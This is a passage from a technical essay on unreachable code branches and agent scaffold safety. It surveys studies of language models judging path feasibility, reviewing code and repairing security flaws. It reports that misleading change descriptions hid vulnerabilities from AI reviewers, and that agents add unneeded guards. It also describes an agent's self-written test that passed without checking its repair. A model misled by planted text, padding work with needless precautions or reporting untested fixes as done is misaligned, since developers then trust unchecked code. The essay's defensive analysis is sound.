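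Li and colleagues say they saw very few labels that were too broad or too narrow, but they give no false-alarm rate. They reported previously unknown violations in 26 skills to the maintainers and the marketplace, who had confirmed three by the time the paper was submitted. The 29.9% is therefore less certain than a count of crashes, because anyone can check a crash by rerunning it.

Whether fuzzing misses a violation also depends on how it generates inputs. On a sample of 50 skills, SEFZ found violations in 17. When Li and colleagues replaced its language-model changes with rephrasings picked at random from a fixed list, it found violations in only 8. The weaker version therefore missed at least 9 skills that the full version caught.

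The 282 skills in which SEFZ found no violations may still have some. SEFZ stopped after 15 rounds in a row without a new violation, so it tested some of these skills for only 15 rounds. Even if those rounds had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation per round would be about 18%. An agent may also respond differently to the same request each time. If a request leads to a violation in one run out of ten, three runs will miss it 73% of the time.

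## Language models as reviewers of reachability

Developers increasingly ask language models to review code, and within seconds a model can give a confident opinion on whether a branch can run. The value of that opinion depends largely on whether anyone can check it. A model can help with reachability in three ways:

| Task for the model | How to check the answer | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
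| Find an input that reaches the branch | Run the program on that input | A wasted run |
| Judge that no input reaches the branch | No single run can check it | A reachable branch goes untested |
| Propose an invariant that excludes the branch | Give it to a solver or proof checker | A failed proof, if the checker works on the real program |

If a developer asks a model for an input that reaches branch 4 of the file-tool check, the model might suggest a rename. The developer can test this by sending a rename through the whole scaffold and seeing whether branch 4 runs, however the model came up with the idea. If the developer instead asks whether branch 4 is unreachable, the model may say that it is, because the tool offers only reads and writes. That answer sounds just as convincing after the colleague adds rename as it did before, and a model could give it without ever opening the list of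 operations.

The same difference arises when developers use models to sort through warnings from static analysers, tools that look for faults without running the code and produce many false alarms. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that confirming a warning takes one execution that triggers the error, while dismissing it means claiming that no execution can.

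### Finding an input and ruling one out

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on both kinds of task. The tasks were in Python, which lacks established tools for turning the conditions along a path into formulas for a solver. A path is infeasible if no input makes the program follow it, and a branch is unreachable only if every path leading to it is infeasible.

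The researchers tested whether models could find an input that follows a given path through a program from start to finish. They ran 210 solutions to programming puzzles on example inputs and recorded 509 paths, which averaged 103 branch statements. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, succeeding on 65.6% of the paths, and the weakest model succeeded on 11.4%. All five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat all nine others. On paths with more than 50 branch conditions, even the strongest models usually succeeded less than 40% of the time.

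For the second task, the researchers extracted 2,010 paths from 120 programs that could divide by zero, an error that stops a Python program. Two of the researchers labelled the paths by hand. They found that 1,445 led to the error, 307 ran without it, and 258 were infeasible. The models had to choose the right label for each path:

| Model | Paths labelled correctly | Infeasible paths recognised | "Infeasible" answers that were right |
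|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 82.9% | 6.6% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.3% | 14.3% | 26.1% |
| o4-mini | 43.2% | 79.8% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.2% | 96.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-thinking | 29.1% | 97.3% | 16.8% |

The best score, 82.9%, is only 11 percentage points above the 71.9% that a program would score by always answering "division by zero". Qwen3 235B correctly classified only 17 of the 258 infeasible paths. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-thinking correctly classified nearly all of them, but only because they labelled most paths infeasible, including most of those that led to the error.

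The last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a branch. Each of the 14 models was wrong in more than 70% of its "infeasible" answers.

The labels may explain some of these mistakes. A program that stops at an error can't follow the rest of its path, so a model could reasonably call that path infeasible, even though the instructions asked for the "division by zero" label. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in a simpler test, which gave six of the models only the infeasible paths and the ones that ran without error. Between 48% and 54% of the "infeasible" answers were right, depending on the model. Calling every path infeasible would have been right 46% of the time.

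More reasoning did not help with this task. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 46.8% of paths correctly when its reasoning was shorter than 3,000 tokens and 26.5% when it was longer. In one case it found a division by zero, kept reconsidering, and changed its answer to "infeasible". The pattern held among paths of similar length, so the drop in accuracy is probably not just due to harder paths taking more reasoning.

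All 14 models are now outdated, and current models would probably do better. But in later tests of related tasks, models also had difficulty with complex code. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) found that models predict branches much less accurately in complex programs, where conditions are nested inside loops and other conditions. More reasoning effort consistently helped in that study. The two results may differ because predicting a branch usually means following one execution, while declaring a path infeasible means ruling out every execution that could take it.

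*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) comes closer to testing reachability, since the program properties it covers include whether a program ever calls a particular error function. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models remained accurate when the property held but became very poor at detecting violations. A model that always answered "no problem" would show the same pattern. These models called faulty programs correct, while the reasoning models in the Python study called real error paths infeasible. Either mistake would lead a developer to trust code that needed closer review.

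### Letting a solver decide

Models may be more useful if they only prepare the question and a solver answers it. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*, built such a system, called LLM4PFA. It starts from a static analyser's warning that a bad value could travel from one place in a program to another. For example, a null pointer might reach code that tries to read through it. LLM4PFA then examines the functions along the route one at a time:

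1. It collects the conditions that decide whether execution can get through the function.
2. A language model works out what values the variables and function results in those conditions could have, looking up other functions if necessary.
3. The model translates the conditions and values into formulas.
4. The solver Z3 searches for values that satisfy all the formulas. If none exist, LLM4PFA treats the path as infeasible and discards the warning.

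Du and colleagues tested LLM4PFA on 364 warnings about the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the media library Libav. People had checked each warning by hand and found 45 real bugs. Using GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, LLM4PFA removed 72% to 96% of the false alarms, depending on the type of bug. It also discarded 3 of the 45 real bugs, or about 7%. With so few bugs in the sample, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

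A solver's answer can be correct and still mislead, because the model helped to write the formulas. Let *T* be the set of cases in which the real program follows the path, and let *M* be the set of cases that the formulas allow. Z3 can prove that *M* is empty. This shows that *T* is empty only if:

*T* ⊆ *M*

The formulas must allow every case that can really occur. Z3 cannot check this, because it works only with the formulas. An *M* that is too large may leave a false alarm on the list, while one that is too small can remove a real bug.

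A language model makes *M* too small when it overlooks a possible value or adds a condition that the program doesn't enforce. Du and colleagues traced one of the three lost bugs to conditions the system extracted incorrectly. They also instruct the model to consider what functions do "based on their names". This saves time, but a function called "validate" may check much less than its name suggests. In the file-tool example, a model that relied on the comment "cannot happen" might leave rename out of the formulas.

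A simplified version of LLM4PFA, which translated all the conditions at once, kept the bug that the full version dropped because of faulty extraction. It kept the bug only because the solving step failed, and the system keeps any warning it can't resolve. Such failures were common, so the simplified version removed only 38% of the false alarms for the Linux kernel, compared with 90% for the full version.

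### Restricting what the model can assume

Li and colleagues designed EVIDENT to stop a model from narrowing the question by mistake. For each warning, the model writes a harness that sets up the relevant code for a static analyser, Frama-C/Eva, rather than for a fuzzer. The analyser over-approximates the values that can occur, so if it finds no error, none exists in the harness.

The harness may still leave out cases that occur in the real program. EVIDENT therefore lets each number that matters to the warning take any value its type allows, instead of letting the model choose the values. EVIDENT also checks that the harness includes the steps in the original warning. It discards a warning only if the harness passes these checks and the analyser rules out the error.

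One bug in an Android driver shows why the restriction matters. The code compared an input with a limit just before using it, but the program copied the input into a variable with a narrower range, which changed some values. The operation was therefore less safe than the comparison made it look. An earlier model-based filter and a human reviewer had both dismissed the warning. A model writing a harness could have made the same mistake by limiting the input to its normal range, and the analyser would then have correctly found no error in the harness. EVIDENT kept the full range and found the bug again.

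Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with methods that let the model make the final decision, using 200 warnings about Android drivers. Of these, 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. The results with GPT-5.5 were:

| Who decides | Overall accuracy | Confirmed bugs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser (EVIDENT) | 71% | 0 of 40 |
| Model | 73–76.5% | 11–18 of 40 |

The model-decided methods scored higher because they removed more false alarms, and the test set contained four times as many false alarms as bugs. They also missed 27.5% to 45% of the real bugs. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reviewer when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

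EVIDENT lost none of the 40 confirmed bugs with any of the four models tested, and it removed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms. With a sample that small, the rate of loss could still be as high as about 7% (the 95% upper bound). Li and colleagues say their checks catch common mistakes in a harness but don't prove it includes every case that matters.

A proposed invariant avoids this difficulty if the checker works on the real program, because a false invariant fails the check. For example, Claude wrote the proofs for 123 libraries, and the compiled code determined what they had to cover. But in LLM4PFA and EVIDENT, the model also helps describe the program, so it can remove the case that matters before the solver or analyser starts.

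### Searching for flaws without a warning

Without a static analyser's warning showing where to look, a model has much less to go on when a reviewer asks it to find problems in a set of files. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this task with skills written for security reviews.

They chose 37 skills with different procedures and 100 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that had become public in June 2026. Claude Code ran every skill on every vulnerability with four different models, for a total of 14,800 runs. The researchers told the agent which files the eventual repair had changed, so it didn't have to search the whole kernel. They then compared its report with the repair:

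| What the agent identified | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The right function | 24.4% |
| The right function and the right statement in it | 18.3% |
| The right type of vulnerability | 15.7% |
| All three | 11.1% |

In 71.2% of runs, the agent got none of the three right. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got all three right in 20.2% of its runs, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 5.5%. Results also varied by skill, from 3% with the worst to 15.75% with the best. Several of the better skills made the agent verify a suspected flaw before reporting it.

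Agents did best with code that accesses memory outside a block's bounds. They were fully correct in 39.5% of runs for writes and 29.2% for reads. The evidence for such errors is often in one place, where the reviewer can compare an index with the size of the memory it refers to.

The benchmark also included "reachable assertions", the closest match to a branch that a programmer thought impossible. An assertion is a condition that must be true at a certain point in the program, and the flaw is that some input can make it false. Agents were fully correct in fewer than 5% of runs on these flaws. To find one, a reviewer has to work out which states the rest of the program can produce, and the relevant code may be far from the assertion.

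Xue and colleagues also looked for the causes of failure. The most common, at 29.3%, was that the agent never properly analysed relevant code that was available to it. In another 4.2%, the agent dismissed a suspected flaw, or stopped investigating it, without answering the question that would have settled it. A language model assigned these causes, and human reviewers confirmed 80.5% of its choices in a sample of 374.

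These detection rates determine how much a clean report is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before the review, that the code contains a particular flaw, and let *d* be the chance that the review finds the flaw if it exists. If the review doesn't report it, the remaining chance is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 20%. If the review finds such flaws 24.4% of the time, a rate that counts every run that named the right function, a clean report lowers the chance from 20% to about 16%. With a detection rate of 5%, the chance falls only to about 19%, and with a rate of 90% it would fall to 2.4%.

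Repeating the review helps only if different runs miss different things. If the agent keeps overlooking the same file, ten clean reports are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

A model revised five of the best skills after studying their failures. On 100 new vulnerabilities, the share of fully correct runs nearly doubled, from 6.05% to 11.2%, but the agents still failed to describe the flaw correctly in almost nine runs out of ten.

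### Comments that say the code is safe

Branch 4 has the comment "cannot happen", and a model reviewing the check reads that comment along with the code. If such comments affect its verdict, the model can repeat the author's mistake about whether the branch is reachable.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several experiments on this question. Shahriar and colleagues added context to code samples, such as a note that an automated analysis had marked a function as safe or vulnerable. The added context influenced all eight models they tested. It mainly changed how readily a model reported a problem, rather than how well it could tell faulty code from sound code.

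Text written to deceive can have a much stronger effect. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that misleading descriptions of proposed code changes could hide 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated review systems. Clumsier attempts sometimes backfired and made the model more likely to flag the change.

Thornton, by contrast, found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. The benchmark had only 100 samples, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points. Susceptibility probably depends on the model and on how the text is written, so a developer can't assume that a newer model ignores misleading comments.

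ALIBI, another experiment in *Trusting the Tool*, tested defences against comments that made false claims about safety. Separating unverifiable comments from the code worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

Removing comments can hide the assumption on which a branch depends. One solution is to have a model review the code without comments, then check separately whether each factual claim in the comments is still true. Function names can still influence the model's review.

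### Agents that add too many guards

Models can dismiss cases that might occur, but coding agents also write code to handle cases that the project has already ruled out. The extra code makes programs longer and harder to maintain, so developers may tell an agent to avoid redundant guards. To follow that instruction, the agent has to decide which cases are impossible.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of unnecessary precautions in *ParanoiaEval*. They built 200 pairs of programming tasks from 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in a pair differ in one fact, so that a precaution is unnecessary in one task but may be needed in the other. Eight models attempted the tasks in Claude Code or Codex, for a total of 9,600 runs.

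In a quarter of the pairs, the fact shows that a particular failure cannot occur. The grounds include:

- inputs that come only from inside the program
- types or data formats that exclude the bad value
- files that the project's own code produces
- a fixed set of supported software versions

Agents took precautions against the failure in 30.2% of runs when the project contained the fact that made it impossible, and in 39.2% when it did not. The small difference suggests that agents often add guards out of habit rather than because of what the project contains. Claude Haiku 4.5 took precautions in 28.7% of runs in both versions.

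Twenty experienced developers rated finished tasks without knowing which model had done them. They gave runs with unnecessary precautions of any kind an average of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for runs without them. They would have accepted the result unchanged in 38% of the runs with such precautions and 78% of the others.

The grounds in the list are sensible, but programmers gave similar ones before the failures at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. One pair of tasks shows how easily such a ground can change. The agent has to replace an expression in two places with a Python method that exists only from version 3.10 onwards. The project supports only version 3.10 and later, so a guard for older versions would be redundant. In the second task, according to a note in the same file, a separate tool copies this code and still uses Python 3.8. The guard then has a purpose because the same code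 has to run somewhere new, as with Ariane 5.

ParanoiaEval does not penalise an agent for omitting a necessary guard. In the Python pair, the reference solution omits the guard in both versions, and both use the same test for success. An agent could therefore pass while breaking the tool that uses Python 3.8. An agent with a low score for unnecessary precautions writes few redundant guards, but it may also write few necessary ones.

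An instruction to avoid redundant guards is safer if it specifies what counts as proof that a guard is redundant. A developer might let an agent omit a guard when the language enforces the type, but require it to ask the user when the only evidence is a comment or the current list of callers.

### When author and reviewer make the same mistake

An agent that repairs a security flaw has to decide which branches to change, and it can fix one but leave another that still allows what the repair should prevent. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) describes a program that should give files in a restricted folder only to registered callers. GPT-5.6 Sol made the program handle file paths more safely but left a branch that exempted some callers from registration, so an unregistered caller could still read a restricted file.

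The repair limited which locations the program could read but did not limit who could request a read. The exemption was in a helper function the agent had not edited, so a reviewer who looked only at the changed lines would not have seen it.

SecProbe contains 353 such repair tasks. AI agents built the programs and planted the flaws, and nine models tried to find and repair them using two scaffolds. The best combination of model and scaffold fully repaired 28.3% of the programs. Luo and colleagues attribute 37.9% of the unsuccessful attempts to repairs that protected some affected functions or paths and missed others. Another 20.6% failed to enforce the program's own rules, such as who may do what.

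In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a test for its own repair. The program was meant to accept each one-time code only once, so the test repeated an earlier request and expected a refusal. The program refused, but only because a different check found that the request was out of date. The test therefore passed even though the check for reused codes was still missing. A better test would have satisfied every other check, so that only the reused code could cause a refusal.

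The agent had misunderstood its repair, and its test did not reveal this. The same could happen when a model reviews code that it wrote. The chance that both author and reviewer miss a case is the chance that the author overlooks it multiplied by the chance that the reviewer also overlooks it, given that the author did. If each overlooks 20% of cases independently, both miss only 4%, but if the reviewer always makes the author's mistakes, both miss 20% and the review adds nothing.

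Direct measurements of *b* for models reviewing their own code are hard to find, and *b* can't be estimated from one case. But there is reason to expect it to be higher than for an independent reviewer, because the model reviewing the code has the same training as when it wrote it and, in the same session, can also see its earlier reasoning. A different reviewer may not be independent either. Both a model and a person missed the Android bug, probably because they relied on the same nearby comparison.

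Agreement between two reviews by the same model is weak evidence that they are correct, because the model may make the same mistake twice. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna rate one repair for each of the 353 tasks twice, in separate calls. The two ratings were within 20 points of each other on a 100-point scale for 88.4% of the repairs. Tests also missed some faults, as security experts judged 8 of 100 repairs incomplete even though they had passed every test.

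A second reviewer is more likely to catch the author's mistake if it starts from different information. For the file tool, a reviewer given only the permission check and its tests finds the same two operations and four branches the author considered. If it starts from the tool's current definition instead, it finds the rename operation before reading the permission check, and can then check which branch would handle it.

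## Making a branch harmless if it is reached

Proofs, fuzzing and reviews help developers judge whether a branch can run, but developers can also change what happens if it does. Suppose a million tests never reached branch 4 of the file-tool check, so about 30 of the next ten million calls could still reach it. If those 30 calls do reach it, a branch that allows calls would let through 30 unchecked actions, while a branch that refuses them would make 30 people lose a little time.

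### Refusing in the last branch

The simplest repair changes what the last line of the check does:

```
4  else (cannot happen):     refuse and report
```

A refusal satisfies the strictness rule for fallbacks, whatever the full check would have returned. When the colleague adds rename, the first rename fails instead of running unchecked, probably while the colleague is still testing the new feature.

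If a refusal includes the reason, the agent can often finish the job with operations that the check can handle, such as reading the file and writing its contents under the new name.

A last branch that refuses calls protects only against those that reach it. A rename that the colleague had classed as a write could still move a file out of the project through branch 2.

### Making the compiler find the missing case

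Compilers for many languages can check that code handles every value of a type. The developer declares the kinds of operation as a fixed list and writes one case for each, with no "else". If someone later adds rename to the list, the program won't compile until they decide how the guard should handle it.

An "else" defeats this method because it covers any operation the developer left out, so the compiler reports nothing. But omitting the "else" is risky in TypeScript, which does not enforce types on tool calls at runtime. TypeScript programmers can instead keep the "else" and, inside it, assign the leftover value to a variable whose type has no values. That line doesn't compile if the check has missed a declared operation, and the same branch rejects any undeclared operation that arrives at runtime.

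*coding-style.rst* (Hildenbrand, 2022), a set of coding rules for the Linux kernel, encourages compile-time checks because they have no effect on the running program. The kernel documentation's *Deprecated Interfaces, Language Features, Attributes, and Conventions* requires every case in a switch statement to end with an explicit instruction. In C, a case without one continues into the next, which has caused many flaws. In a permission check, a "refuse" case could continue into an "allow" case and change the result.

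The compiler can force a programmer to decide how to handle an operation, but it can't ensure that the decision is good. A colleague in a hurry might handle rename the same way as read. The compiler also can't check operations that are added after the code is compiled, so if users can connect new tools to a running scaffold, only the refusing branch protects them.

### Running exactly what was checked

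Several of the flaws in Claude Code arose because the scaffold ran something other than what it had approved. The file tool could do the same if the permission check and the code that carries out the request each read the request's text separately. They may interpret it differently, or a link may change between the check and the action.

A safer order for a write is:

1. Convert the text into a structured record once, and use only the record from then on.
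2. Follow the path to the folder it leads to, and keep that folder open.
3. Check the operation and the open folder.
4. If the answer is "allow", create an approved call that no other code can alter.
5. Carry out the approved call in the folder that is already open, without following a link in the file's own name.

The code for step 5 should accept only approved calls, and only the permission check should be able to create them. A developer who forgets to run the check then gets an error instead of an unchecked write. If the check crashes, no approved call exists, so the user's files don't change. When a person has to decide, the scaffold should build the question from the same record so they see where the file will actually go.

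### Reporting an impossible event

The user notices a refusal, but the scaffold's developers may never hear about it, so they need an alert in any branch they believe is unreachable. The Linux kernel uses soft assertions for this. If the supposedly impossible condition occurs, the kernel logs a warning with a trace of how the program got there, then continues.

The Linux kernel documentation reserves these warnings for situations developers expect to be unreachable. It recommends an ordinary log message for events that are undesirable but possible. In the file tool, a write outside the project should go in the ordinary log, because branch 3 exists to handle it. A call that reaches branch 4 should alert a developer. Developers would soon learn to ignore the alert if both events triggered it.

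Alarms also help with fuzzing, because without one a fuzzer could reach branch 4 without anyone noticing. In a discussion that began with Elder's April 2024 proposal in *Documentation*, the kernel developer Jason Gunthorpe guessed that 30% to 40% of the fuzzer-found bugs he had handled were revealed by correctly used warnings. He pointed out that fuzzers don't treat ordinary log messages as faults.

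Hildenbrand's rules recommend issuing a warning only once, because a supposedly impossible condition that occurs once tends to recur, and repeated warnings can fill the log or slow the machine. An agent that keeps retrying a refused call could cause the same problem. If the file tool reported each unfamiliar operation once and kept a running count, repeated renames would not hide another unexpected operation in the log.

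### Whether to stop the program

When code reaches a branch that its developers believed unreachable, they were wrong about something and don't yet know how much else is wrong. Linux developers have long disagreed about what the kernel should do in that situation. Besides soft assertions, the kernel has hard ones, which end the running process and often crash the whole machine.

Ruohonen (2024), in *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel*, counted both kinds in 74 major releases, from the start of the kernel's third series to the early part of its sixth. The growth rates below come from S-shaped curves fitted to the counts:

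| Part of the kernel | Growth rate, source files | Growth rate, soft assertions | Hard assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-specific code | Files decreased | 0.053 | Roughly stable |
| Device drivers | 0.074 | 0.068 | Roughly stable |
| File systems | 0.031 | 0.055 | Decreased |
| Networking | 0.078 | 0.061 | Decreased |
| Sound | 0.057 | 0.272 | Decreased |
| Everything else | 0.065 | 0.058 | Increased |

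Soft assertions have grown about as fast as the code or faster, and the file system and networking code eventually had more than one per file. The decline in hard assertions has been slight, and it has been gradual except for a sudden drop in networking. Ruohonen suggests that drivers and processor-specific code may keep their hard assertions because recovery is especially difficult close to the hardware. The counts show how developers write code, but not how often assertions fail or whether the kernel has become more reliable.

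The main argument for continuing is that a crashed machine can't report what went wrong. Torvalds (2021), who created Linux, describes a soft assertion in *Introduce the pkill_on_warn boot parameter* as one that lets the kernel keep running so that somebody can learn of the failure. In 2022 he opposed a new hard assertion with a clearer name, writing that the aim was to get rid of code that kills the machine. Ending just one process is also risky, because that process may hold locks that others need.

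Hildenbrand's rules therefore forbid new hard assertions, except for major corruption that leaves no way to continue. They leave the decision to crash to the user, who can turn on a setting that halts the machine at any warning. Torvalds sees two good uses for that setting, on test machines and in huge fleets of interchangeable machines, where some fail every day anyway and others take over their work.

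Some developers would rather stop the system than let it continue after a warning. *What to do in response to a kernel warning* (Corbet, 2021) reports James Bottomley's argument that a warning means the kernel is in an unknown state, so the only rational choices are to accept the risk or restart the whole system. Lukas Bulwahn, who works on Linux for safety-critical uses, favoured halting, as long as developers reserve warnings for truly unexpected conditions. He added that the halt itself can fail, for example if it waits forever for a lock.

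Alexander Popov proposed a compromise in which the kernel kills whichever process was running when the warning appeared. Torvalds objected that this process may have nothing to do with the fault. One of Corbet's readers recalled a screen-locking program that unlocked the screen when it crashed. Stopping a protective program can remove the protection. This is a reason to make the file tool refuse every request when its permission check isn't running.

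The 2024 discussion showed that the effect of a soft assertion depends on who runs the software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, asked developers to stop adding them because Samsung phones and cloud servers run with the halting setting on, so a warning crashes them. Eric Biggers replied that people who choose the setting want the crash, so that somebody finds and fixes the bug. Gunthorpe thought it was strange to offer the setting while discouraging the warnings that make it useful.

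Some responses are stronger than a warning but milder than a crash. Corbet's readers mention virtual-machine software that refuses all requests after an internal error, and a file system that switched to read-only when it detected a problem. An agent scaffold can do the same, and how much it should refuse depends on whether its own data are still reliable. If branch 4 receives an unknown operation, the input is strange but the check's own data are probably sound, so the scaffold can refuse that call and continue. If the scaffold finds that users have answered more questions than it asked, its records are wrong and its next answers may be too, so it should refuse every tool call until somebody restarts it.

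Halting every session after any strange request would also be a mistake, because anyone able to influence one tool call could then interrupt them all. A single flight plan stopped the NATS system in a similar way.

### Code that tests cannot reach

A branch that runs only when something impossible happens is also hard to test. Aviation has formal rules for such code in DO-178C, guidance that authorities in the United States and Europe use when they certify airborne software. The amount of code that tests must execute depends on how critical the software is, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains:

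| Level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|
| A | Every decision, with each condition in it shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Every statement |
| D | No coverage requirement |

*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that only tests based on the software's requirements count towards this coverage. Developers can't write a test just to run a missed line, so they have to find out why the requirements-based tests missed it. NASA's *SWE-189* gives four possible reasons: a missing requirement, a missing test, dead code or deactivated code.

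The older DO-178B defined dead code as the result of a design error, with no requirement behind it, according to the software company Security Reviewer. Deactivated code is included on purpose, and DO-178C expects developers to trace it to requirements, identify it in their plans, and build a mechanism that prevents it from running by accident. Developers may be able to do less verification for deactivated code that no configuration should run, but the safety of doing so depends on that mechanism.

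The original branch 4 fits neither category well. The file tool isn't required to allow operations it doesn't recognise, and only the list of operations stops the branch from running. An aviation team would have to remove the line or document its purpose. "The check refuses any operation it does not recognise" is a sensible requirement, and a developer can test it by giving the check an invented operation. DO-178C's guidance also calls for requirements that specify the correct response to abnormal inputs, rather than relying on programmers' defensive habits.

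Some code remains out of reach even with good requirements. Weiss, Schulz and Wittner (2026), in *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software*, describe a process in which every part of the code ends up either covered or justified. For each gap, the team adds a test or a requirement, removes the code, or records why it can stay untested. Acceptable reasons include:

- defensive code that should exist but should not run in normal operation
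- extreme conditions that are too expensive to create in a test
- states that would be dangerous to provoke on the real system
- features or variants that the current configuration does not use
- third-party libraries that the product uses only in part

The team links each reason for leaving code uncovered to that exact code, and tools help people review the decision again after the code changes. Weiss and colleagues work for testing companies, but NASA gives similar advice. It wants the reasons for any uncovered code reviewed at major project milestones. For flight software, NASA guidance calls for an updated record of unreachable code at successive reviews, up to the one before launch.

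Choosing the right reason takes judgment because, as *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) notes, developers struggle to tell whether code is unreachable or their tests are incomplete. Full coverage can also hide a gap because it describes only one build. Weiss and colleagues warn that code left out of that build may still ship in another.

### When to reopen a justification

Reviewing a justification whenever somebody edits the branch would not have helped the file tool, because the colleague who added rename never touched the check. A justification therefore needs a link to the fact it depends on, as well as to the code it excuses:

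| Recorded reason | Event that should reopen it |
|---|---|
| The tool offers only read and write | A new tool or operation |
| Only the main chat loop uses this check, so a person can answer questions | A new caller, such as a job that runs overnight |
| No link inside the project leads out of it | A change in what sandboxed programs may create |
| The model always supplies a path | A switch to another model |
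| Only the installer writes the settings file | Another program gains write access to the folder |

An alarm from the branch should reopen any of them at once, since it proves that the justification was wrong.

Developers can automate some of this. The build system can store the tool's list of operations with the justification for branch 4 and stop the release if the list changes. It can also search for new callers of the check. Changes in the environment are harder to detect because they may happen on a customer's machine or in a product the team doesn't control, so regular reviews are useful for those.

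A long record without trouble should not prevent a team from reopening a justification. When aviation teams use past service as evidence, DO-178C has them consider changes to the software, differences in the environment, and whether the code was active during that time. If a branch has never run, years of service provide no evidence of what it would do.

### What the extra caution costs

Refusing by default blocks some legitimate work. The repaired branch 4 refuses every rename until somebody updates the check, even though most renames are harmless. But the old branch would have allowed all renames without checking their destinations, and with so many refusals, somebody will probably fix the check quickly.

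Asking the user relies on a person to judge a request that the check's author never considered. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

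Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of respondents who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

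These answers are people's own accounts of their habits, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be reasonable. Respondents who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were also somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand, though the survey can't show what causes what. Still, its results agree with Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command. In branch 4, asking is a poor substitute for refusing, and extra questions may make people pay less attention to the important ones.

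Wu and colleagues suggest that approval questions show which files an action will touch and what it will change, but they have not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions. For four of the seven types of action, people who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve without close review, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

Making actions reversible can reduce the need for refusals and questions. If the file tool records each rename and can undo it, allowing a doubtful rename inside the project does little harm. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, respondents mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes in 34 of 175 answers. But no tool can take back a file once someone else has copied it, so the scaffold should still refuse a rename that moves a file into a shared folder.

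Extra protection also means more code to maintain. Every guard needs a test or a justification, and developers in the ParanoiaEval study rated work lower when it contained unnecessary precautions. Complicated recovery code can fail too, as many error handlers did in the study by Yuan and colleagues. The kernel developer Ingo Molnar, whom Hildenbrand cites, preferred warnings with no recovery code unless somebody expected the condition to occur. The repaired branch 4 adds very little code, since it can use the same refusal code as branch 3, which runs regularly in ordinary use.

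### A second layer with a different assumption

Developers often accept a doubtful branch because another layer of protection stands behind it. The second layer helps much less if it depends on the same assumption as the first. Let *q* be the chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case both layers fail. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that each layer fails for separate reasons of its own when the assumption is true. The chance that both fail is:

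*q* + (1 − *q*)*ab*

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1%. With no shared assumption, both layers fail in 0.01% of cases. If they share an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being false, the figure rises to 0.51%, about 50 times as high. Adding a third layer that relies on the same assumption lowers it only to 0.50%.

A second program might examine every read and write after the file tool's permission check has approved it. If that program was also written for only two operations, a rename passes through both. The spare unit on Ariane 5 and the backup system at NATS failed in this way because each ran the same software on the same data as the primary. A sandbox is a better second layer for the file tool. If the operating system stops the tool's process from changing anything outside the project, it blocks the rename regardless of how the tool labels it. The sandbox also relies on assumptions,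 such as that it covers the file tool as well as shell commands, but a new operation doesn't make them false.

Human approval is not a fully independent layer of protection either. Wu and colleagues found that respondents who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Users with the loosest permission rules may therefore also pay the least attention to the approval requests they still get.

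Developers can test the second layer on its own by switching off the permission check in a test environment and having the file tool try to rename a file out of the project. If the file moves, the sandbox does not prevent that mistake, and the user's files depend on branch 4 alone.
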